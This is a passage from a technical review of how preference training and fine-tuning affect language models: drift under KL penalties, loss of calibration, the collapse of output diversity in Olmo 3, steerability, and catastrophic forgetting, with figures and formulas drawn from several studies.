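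| α, with β = 0.1 | Share of the answer that 60% prefer | How much less likely the strange answer is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary KL penalty) | 98% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16 times |
| 1 | 60% | 4 times |

Because strange texts vastly outnumber ordinary ones, α = 1 would be dangerous for long answers unless the reward were reliably lower for the strange ones. Using α = 1 is more plausible for a choice between a few fixed options. Setting both α and β to 1 would give the 60–40 split without flattening the reference, but all rewards would then have less effect. A one-point improvement in quality would multiply an answer's odds by only 2.7.

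Slocum and colleagues report that their method produced more varied text and a wider range of viewpoints, and that it helped on hard problems where the model makes many attempts. The method resembles raising the sampling temperature after ordinary training, except that the formula above acts on whole answers, while temperature acts on one token at a time. In their experiments, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature did.

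Removing the reference appears riskier. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus and no reference model worked poorly when the model learned from its own new outputs. SimPO, a related method without a reference, does well on fixed sets of comparisons. The difference fits the critics' practical case for the penalty, since a model that keeps generating new text has more chances to reach answers that the reward model scores inaccurately.

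### Calibration as a use for the distribution

Calibration is a reason to keep the original distribution that does not depend on taste. If a model gives the same answer to a medical question in 70% of samples, and answers with that level of agreement are right 70% of the time, a user can treat agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention this use, noting that larger models tend to give well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, which makes them safer to deploy where mistakes have serious consequences.

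Optimisation can destroy this information while improving the answers. Suppose that, on each of a large group of questions it cannot tell apart, a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and that these are also the chances that each is right. Sampling from this calibrated model gives a correct answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If correct answers are then rewarded with 1 and wrong ones with 0, the first answer earns 0.4 more on average. At β = 0.1, the tilt therefore multiplies its odds by $e^{4}$, about 55, and the model gives it 99% of the time. Accuracy rises to almost 70%, but anyone estimating the model's confidence from its samples would now find it nearly certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

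OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a loss of this kind. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 for the pretrained GPT-4 to 0.074 for the version trained with PPO. This error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. The comparison covers one model and one kind of test, and it uses the probabilities of the answer letters, which are easier to measure than confidence in a written reply.

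*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding to answers in ordinary language. It samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and uses the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on this measure, and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically damaged their calibration. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering also damaged it, so drift from preference optimisation is not the only cause of poor calibration. The paper's explanation is that a base model is calibrated when it can predict its own distribution of final answers before it starts writing, which is much harder if the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

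In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) link the overconfidence of preference-trained models to the same narrowing onto one option. They found that further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field could restore much of the lost calibration. This suggests that a model can regain useful confidence estimates without returning to its original distribution over all texts.

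A developer can also put calibration into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where the model writes a confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, next to its answer. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. This is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. In the experiments, ordinary training on correctness harmed calibration, while this reward greatly improved it with little change in accuracy.

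This is the strongest support for the critics' advice to specify what one wants, because the model can settle on its best answer and still report its uncertainty. It works when the answer can be checked for correctness. For open questions judged by preference, $c$ has no agreed value. Raters may also prefer a confident tone, in which case training can inflate the stated confidence too. The spread of a base model's samples does not depend on these ratings, so it remains a useful second indication of what the model is unsure of.

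## Olmo 3: how much variety is lost, and how much of it was error

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from different good answers and some from mistakes, so whether a model should keep that variety depends partly on how much of it is error. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tried to separate the two using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

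The researchers measured each loss of variety relative to the 7-billion-parameter base model, which they compared with 12 trained checkpoints of the same size from three training routes. The Think models went through SFT on about 2.3 million step-by-step solutions written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples contained no reasoning and came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

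The 15 tasks ranged from summaries and code to short stories and contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

### Four measures of variety

The simplest measure of variety counts the distinct n-grams (runs of up to five consecutive tokens) in a text and divides by the number expected if a text of that length drew its n-grams at random. It compares only wording, so it can't detect that "The boy left home" and "A lad ran away" describe the same event.

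Embedding distance measures how much the answers differ in meaning. As in MAUVE, a separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over the 120 possible pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the embeddings are identical and close to 1 when the answers are unrelated.

To measure contradiction, a classifier estimates the probabilities that one answer implies another and that it contradicts it. The score is 1 minus the average difference between these probabilities. It is 0 if the answers all imply one another, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs agreement.

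The Vendi score starts from the same cosine similarities as the embedding distance. It arranges them in a 16-by-16 matrix, divides by 16 and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 for identical answers and 16 for completely dissimilar ones. Researchers often describe it as the number of effective modes, or kinds of answer, which can mislead because the answers may not form distinct groups. For example, if every pair among 16 stories has a similarity of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8125, the other fifteen are 0.0125 each, and the score is 2.7. The stories don't fall into two or three groups, because each is equally similar to all the others.

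The measures can also move in opposite directions. On story prompts, training made the wording more varied but the content more alike. The wording score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The contradiction score hardly changed, from 1.16 to 1.12. Some of the increase in the wording score may be because the trained model repeated itself less within each story.

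### Losses at each stage

The table shows changes in embedding distance as percentages of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

DPO removed almost six times as much variety from Instruct as from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having already lost most of its variety before DPO. As a result, the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what Think usually wrote, and there was little variety left to remove.

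They attribute Think's early loss of variety to the composition of its SFT data. Two teachers with related training tend to write similar solutions, and training with cross-entropy loss makes a model reproduce that narrow range. Variety fell on all 15 tasks, including those whose test prompts had almost no overlap with the training data, so memorisation of test material is unlikely to explain the drop.

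But the comparison with Instruct is confounded, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Variety fell to 38% of the base model's level after Think SFT and then rose to 62% after Instruct SFT, so Instruct's 38% loss is a net figure. Variety fell again to 39% and 34% in the next two stages. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so we don't know how much variety that data would have removed by itself.

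The recovery still shows that the same training method can lower variety in one case and raise it in another. Broader data is a plausible reason for the rise, but the researchers acknowledge that part of it may come from retraining a collapsed model. They also conclude that data affects when variety disappears more than how much remains, since both routes ended with similar levels of variety. That conclusion is less secure because one route branched off from the other.

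DPO's effect also varied between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21% of the base value, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. The preference stage may matter more in other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

Much of the variety behind RL-Zero's 93% remained because training had changed the models so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

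### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, the researchers calculated embedding distance over all the answers, $D_a$, and again over the correct ones, $D_c$. Suppose a base model gives eight similar correct answers and eight wrong ones that differ widely. If training replaces the wrong answers with more correct ones of the same kind, $D_a$ falls sharply and $D_c$ stays the same. A fall in $D_c$ means that the correct answers have become more alike. The share of the loss that comes from this narrowing is

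$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

Karouzos and colleagues report that narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the variety lost on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about format. The share was 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, which implies that most of the loss there was the removal of faulty programs.

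Their detailed results show a smaller contrast. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to their values for the base model and the final Think model.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct answers | Think, all answers | Think, correct answers | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 71% |
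| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |

By the same calculation, narrowing would account for 91% of the IFEval loss and 62% of the MBPP loss in the final Instruct model. Two measures designed for code support the reading that most of the MBPP loss is narrowing. Among MBPP programs that passed their tests, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, and a distance based on code embeddings fell from 0.31 to 0.13.

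IFEval's share is high because an answer counts as correct if it meets the format requirements, whatever else it contains. Removing incorrect answers therefore removes little variety in content, so nearly all of the decline has to appear among the correct ones. A poem in the required format passes whether it is good or terrible, so we can't tell from IFEval whether the lost variety was worth keeping.

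The filter also affects which prompts are counted, because $D_c$ requires at least two correct answers out of 16. If each model's average covers only the prompts where it reached that number, the base model's average comes from easier problems than Think's. Easier problems may have fewer distinct solutions, so the calculation could underestimate how much good variety the base model had.

For HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the researchers attribute less than 10% of the loss to narrowing. That estimate is hard to rely on because they give the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another.

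### Better stories that resemble one another

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers could not apply the same filter. Instead, they used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to compare each trained model's stories with the base model's.

| Model | Effective modes in 16 stories | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | – |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
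| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Think after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Six RL-Zero models | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

Most of the improvement and most of the narrowing had happened by the end of SFT. After that point, we can learn little from the win rates about whether further narrowing was worthwhile, because a model that already beats a weak opponent 97% of the time has almost no room to raise its win rate. None of the models wrote much better stories while keeping the base model's variety. This doesn't prove that better stories require a loss of variety, since each stage of training changed both.

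The judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalise a model for writing much the same story 16 times. Its assessments of quality may also be unreliable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which model judges of creative writing agreed poorly with professional writers. Karouzos and colleagues treat the win rates as supplementary evidence.

We also don't know how many of the base model's 6.9 modes were stories anyone would want to read. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models had more variety than other models when they counted only high-quality outputs. A base model may therefore produce a wider variety of stories overall but fewer distinct good ones.

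### Too varied as well as too uniform

A fall from the base model's level of variety is a loss relative to the base model, which may not be the right standard. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people instead. Their measure is collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For a multiple-choice question, it is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options:

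$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

A ratio $R$ above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied (over-dispersion). If people split 60–40 between two options, their collision probability is 0.52. A model that chooses the more popular option 98% of the time has a collision probability of 0.96, so $R$ is 0.96/0.52, or about 1.85.

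Writing $b(a)$ for the model's probability of option $a$ minus people's shows why errors can go either way:

$$C(\text{model})-C(\text{people})=\sum_a b(a)^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)$$

The first sum always makes the model less varied, but the second can be negative, which makes it more varied. Suppose people split 80–20 between two options and a model that has learned nothing splits 50–50. The first sum is then 0.18 and the second is −0.36, and $R$ is 0.74. The model is too varied because it hasn't learned which option people usually choose.

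Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Before SFT, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to the human level for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B. After SFT on roughly 3,000 human answers, the median for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level, as when Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down.

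The same four models then wrote Python programs, which the researchers compared with solutions people had submitted. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models were too varied and the two Gemma models too uniform, with median ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards 1. The human programs had all passed their tests, but a model's program only had to be valid Python. Some of the excess variety may therefore have been wrong programs, and the Olmo study was designed to avoid counting such errors as variety.

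The researchers also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})}$. SFT on human answers reduces this divergence, so a model that fits the data well enough must have about the right amount of variety. For a survey answer, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1. For a long text, the divergence can easily exceed 1 nat, which makes the bound uninformative because collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

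A model can also vary its answers as much as people do while favouring different ones. If people split 60–40 between two answers and the model splits 40–60, the collision ratio is exactly 1. A developer who wants a model to represent a population has to check which answers it gives, as well as how often two of its answers match.

### When a model can no longer take the other side

Variety by default may matter less if a user can ask for a different kind of answer and get it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes default collapse from steerability. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. Steerability is the model's ability to adopt another perspective when asked. An assistant that normally suggests recipes with meat has a narrow default, but this does little harm if it suggests vegan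 recipes when asked.

The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side and kept some questions for testing. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning from preferences to Llama-3.1. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it chose the matching action both when told to follow one side and when told to follow the other.

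Under SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the test questions. With more training, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty caused a larger decline for the same number of training steps. The decline extended to topics absent from training, and eventually to answers in the models' own words.

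A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses, or because it can't identify which answer belongs to that side. To test which, Dierking and colleagues described a perspective and asked the model which of two answers matched it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer. They then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that wording.

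This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas real assistants are trained with a mixture of aims. The results therefore show what preference training can do, but they do not measure how much steerability existing assistants have lost. They suggest that a narrow default and an inability to leave it are separable problems with different remedies.

For the default itself, the researchers let a developer choose how often each perspective should appear. If $p_{\text{RL}}(s)$ is the share of perspective $s$ after ordinary penalised training and $q(s)$ is the chosen share, the new optimum satisfies

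$$p(s)\;\propto\;p_{\text{RL}}(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w}$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, depends on how strongly training enforces the choice. If ordinary training gives a 98–2 split and the developer wants 60–40, setting $w$ to 0.5 gives about 90–10. The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay as they were. In a small test on one model, a practical version moved the mix of perspectives closer to the target while still increasing the reward on a different value.

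### Raters' liking for the familiar

Even with a KL penalty, small differences in reward can make the optimal model narrow. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces some of these differences to raters' typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text. In preference data, raters favoured answers to which a base model assigned high probability, even when the competing answers were equally correct.

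The tilted-reference formula shows how such a taste can reduce variety. Suppose the learned reward is an answer's quality, $u$, plus a bonus of $\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for being typical. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\tau/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With τ and β both equal to 0.1, training squares the reference probabilities. If two equally good answers have odds of 9:1 under the reference model, training moves the odds to 81:1, so the common answer's share rises from 90% to 98.8%. The bonus that causes this is only 0.22, enough for raters to choose the common answer 55% of the time.

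Labellers do not prefer more likely text in every set of comparisons. Among the Reddit summaries, they slightly favoured the more likely ones when these came from the supervised models, but not when they came from the preference-trained model. This typicality bias also cannot directly explain Olmo 3's largest loss of variety, which happened during SFT, before the model was trained on any comparisons.

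Many developers now use models as raters, and these may have similar preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that model judges prefer text they can easily predict. In its own experiments, post-training made models' stories more predictable but barely increased the models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. So a model whose writing has narrowed does not necessarily have much narrower preferences as a judge.

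### Whether prompting brings variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. They prompt the model to list several answers with a probability for each, and the user can then pick from the list. This can help because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

Much of the method's benefit seems to come from asking for a list, and the probabilities may add little. For simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method's original prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the original prompt covered 89.3%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 77.6%.

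Prompts of this kind may be unable to recover some of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored a block of a trained model's layers to their pretrained values. In three model families, this increased variety in answers to open-ended questions while keeping most of them correct, even when every model already received the list-and-probability prompt.

Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. Their main test was narrower than that, since it only stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and the detailed results support this for most tasks. On Reddit summaries, however, embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose markedly on two sets of news summaries. The summaries also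 got worse. On Reddit posts, their win rate against the reference summaries fell from 38% to 12.5%, so at least some of the recovered variety was probably error.

### Who bears the cost

Someone who asks for one story gains from the better writing and never sees the 15 similar stories the model might have written. They lose out when the default doesn't suit them and they can't steer the model away from it.

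The similarity becomes visible across many users. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that each model has favourite character names, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists because each default answer looks better and the loss of variety shows only across a large collection, so neither casual users nor developers have much reason to object. A rater who compares two answers to one prompt is in the same position as the casual user, so ordinary preference data contains little information about the loss.

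Lost variety causes a different problem for a system that draws many samples and selects or combines them. *PRISM* (2026) points out that repeated samples from a narrow model follow the same paths, so rare but better answers are harder to find, and further reinforcement learning has fewer alternatives to learn from. In the Olmo study, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think's single answers were already right 93% of the time, though, so the narrower model was still more accurate than the base model's majority vote.

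## Learning new tasks: does drift predict forgetting?

Training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others, which is called forgetting. Forgetting would make drift harmful even if every answer on the new task had improved. InstructGPT is an early example. The table shows how much the largest InstructGPT model (175 billion parameters) lost on public benchmarks after PPO, and how much Ouyang and colleagues recovered by mixing pretraining text into the training.

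| Benchmark (with worked examples in the prompt, unless stated) | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP without worked examples (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

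F1 and BLEU both measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The model recovered fully on SQuADv2, but on DROP without worked examples it regained only about 2 of the 14 points it had lost.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues call the losses that come from making a model do what its users intend an alignment tax. They worried that this tax would discourage people from using aligned models. If the aligned model is worse at translation, a customer who needs translation has a reason to keep using the unaligned one, and developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. PPO with pretraining text took little compute compared with pretraining, using 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

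To apply the pretraining term, the software calculates one gradient from the scored answers and one from pretraining text for each small batch, then adds 27.8 times the second to the first. Training used about two million pretraining examples, eight for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured the penalty from the pretrained model instead of the SFT checkpoint and raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover. One likely reason is that the penalty covers only the prompts used in training, so a model can stay close to GPT-3 on customers' requests and still change on encyclopaedia text. The pretraining term acts on such text directly.

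Pulling the model back towards web text also undid some of PPO's gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For the largest model, PPO raised the share of true and informative answers from 25% to 75%, and adding pretraining text lowered it to 69%. For the smallest model, PPO raised the share from 19% to 52%, and adding pretraining text lowered it to 29%, undoing most of the gain. People repeat these misconceptions on the web, so the drift away from web text was probably worth keeping here.

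Some of the measured tax may also reflect a change of style. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "That would be ages 25 to 44", the answer is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 is 0.6. Worked examples in the prompt show a model the expected format, which may be why the pretraining text seemed to recover so much more on DROP with them than without. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

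### Many ways to solve the same task

The InstructGPT results show that training can cause forgetting, but not what determines how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that this depends on how far the model drifts on the new task, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to cause less drift than SFT.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Drift here means distance from these starting models, so it excludes any change between pretraining and that point. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT used worked solutions from stronger models. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six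 unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, because a high learning rate can make any method forget. They then compared the best combinations of new skill and retained skill that each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly level as the new skill improved. SFT could reach similar skill on the new task only by losing old skills, most steeply in mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

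A small experiment with images shows why two equally accurate models can differ so much in drift. A network is given a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Suppose the starting network gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. The nearest perfect solution keeps the even labels equally likely, at 20% each, and its KL from the starting network is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. In one of the SFT runs, the training data labelled every even digit 0. A network that learns this is also perfectly accurate, but its KL from the starting network is ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats.

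Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward tends towards the nearer solution because of how it samples. The network outputs correct labels in proportion to their current probabilities, and training reinforces the ones it outputs. No demonstrations train it to prefer 0 to 8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL from the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

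The proof assumes that the set of distributions a model can represent has a simple geometric form, which is generally not true of neural networks. In practice, training can end far from the nearest solution. In the "Paris" experiment, the trained model repeated the word far more often than that solution would, so the result is best read as a tendency.

### Own samples or negative examples?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on answers the model has just written and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to test these two differences separately on the chemistry task.

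| Method | Who wrote the answers | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model, during training | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model, during training | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models, in advance | Yes | High |
| SFT | Another model, in advance | No | High |

Training on fresh samples from the model itself reduced both drift and forgetting, whether or not the method used wrong answers. The result for SimPO, the only preference-training loss in the comparison, suggests that training on fixed pairs can cause as much forgetting as imitation does. But this may not carry over to DPO on the model's own answers, because SimPO has no reference model and the pairs contrasted correct and incorrect chemistry answers from outside models.

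Two further tests in the digit experiment suggest that forgetting depends on which distribution the network learns, and that reinforcement learning has no special ability to prevent it. In one, the researchers calculated the nearest perfect solution for each image and used SFT to teach it. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. In the other, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both the new and the old task.

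### Where the 0.96 comes from

Shenfeld and colleagues report that KL on the new task predicts forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs. This figure comes from the digit experiment, in which they took a three-layer network that had learned from 500 digit images and 500 clothing images, trained it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. They did roughly 500 runs for each training method. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. They attribute the lower figure to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

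The digit experiment also let them compare KL with other possible predictors.

| Predictor of forgetting in the digit experiment | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the starting model to the trained model | 0.96 |
| KL from the trained model to the starting model | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, by three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

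The best predictor of forgetting is the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model, measured on samples from the starting model. The usual KL penalty runs in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the starting model. The first divergence also grows as training makes the starting model's mistakes less likely. If the starting model is right half the time and the trained model is right 99% of the time, it is 1.61 nats, assuming nothing else changes. At 99.99% accuracy it is 3.91 nats, while the second divergence rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. A developer who used the first divergence as a warning of forgetting would therefore have to allow for how well the model had learned the new task. The theorem about nearest solutions concerns the second divergence, so it doesn't directly explain why the first predicts forgetting slightly better.

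Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the lower benchmark scores reflected more than a change of format by comparing language models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. They chose models with similar accuracy on the new task. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This is evidence that SFT changed more than the format, although changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment. The researchers say they do not know why a larger KL on one task should damage performance on another.

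### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree with the first team about the model's own samples but are more doubtful about KL. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following instructions about format, answering general-knowledge questions, and solving arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The tests for forgetting included mathematics, two sets of safety prompts, and whichever of the new tasks the model had not trained on.

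SFT on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model often severely damaged the trained model's other abilities. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost nothing on other tasks. Before training, its answers to ordinary chat requests beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This win rate fell to 0.0% after SFT on the puzzles and was 42.0% after GRPO.

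The researchers also measured KL from the starting model to the trained one. In their "Self-SFT" runs, the demonstrations were correct answers that the starting model had written before training. Each cell below gives the KL in nats, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT on another model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
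| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. Llama drifted 70.6 nats when trained on arithmetic with GRPO and forgot nothing, while Qwen drifted only 3.0 nats when trained on general knowledge with Self-SFT and lost 14 points. Chen and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so a linear fit accounts for 27% of the variation.

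Much of the gap between the two papers may come from pooling different tasks. KL values are far larger for arithmetic than for the other two tasks, perhaps because the answers are longer, but the losses are not. The correlation across all 18 pairs of values in the table is 0.52, but within each new task it is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and arithmetic. Each per-task figure uses only six points, and GRPO's low values account for much of the pattern. Still, the figures suggest that KL can help compare training runs on the same task but is of little use for comparing runs across tasks.

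Measurement and design may explain some of the rest. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so their estimates could be inaccurate, because single answers can differ by hundreds of nats. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can capture a nonlinear relationship, and they varied the training settings of one language model instead of comparing several. KL on the new task also doesn't measure changes on other prompts. InstructGPT's results had already suggested this limitation, since its strong penalty was ineffective.

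### Why correct samples from the starting model were not enough

The Self-SFT results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*. Sampling from the starting model and keeping only correct answers produces the nearest perfect distribution described earlier. SFT on that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning in the digit experiment, but far more in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

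The two results are compatible if Self-SFT trained the model towards the nearest solution but didn't reach it. A network can learn the whole distribution over ten labels, but a long written answer has far too many alternatives to be covered by the five samples Chen and colleagues drew for each prompt. Two passes through those samples can teach the model those particular texts rather than the whole distribution. On general knowledge, Self-SFT moved Llama 39.3 nats and GRPO moved it 4.1, so a much nearer solution was available. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then didn't become as good at the new task, even with more training.

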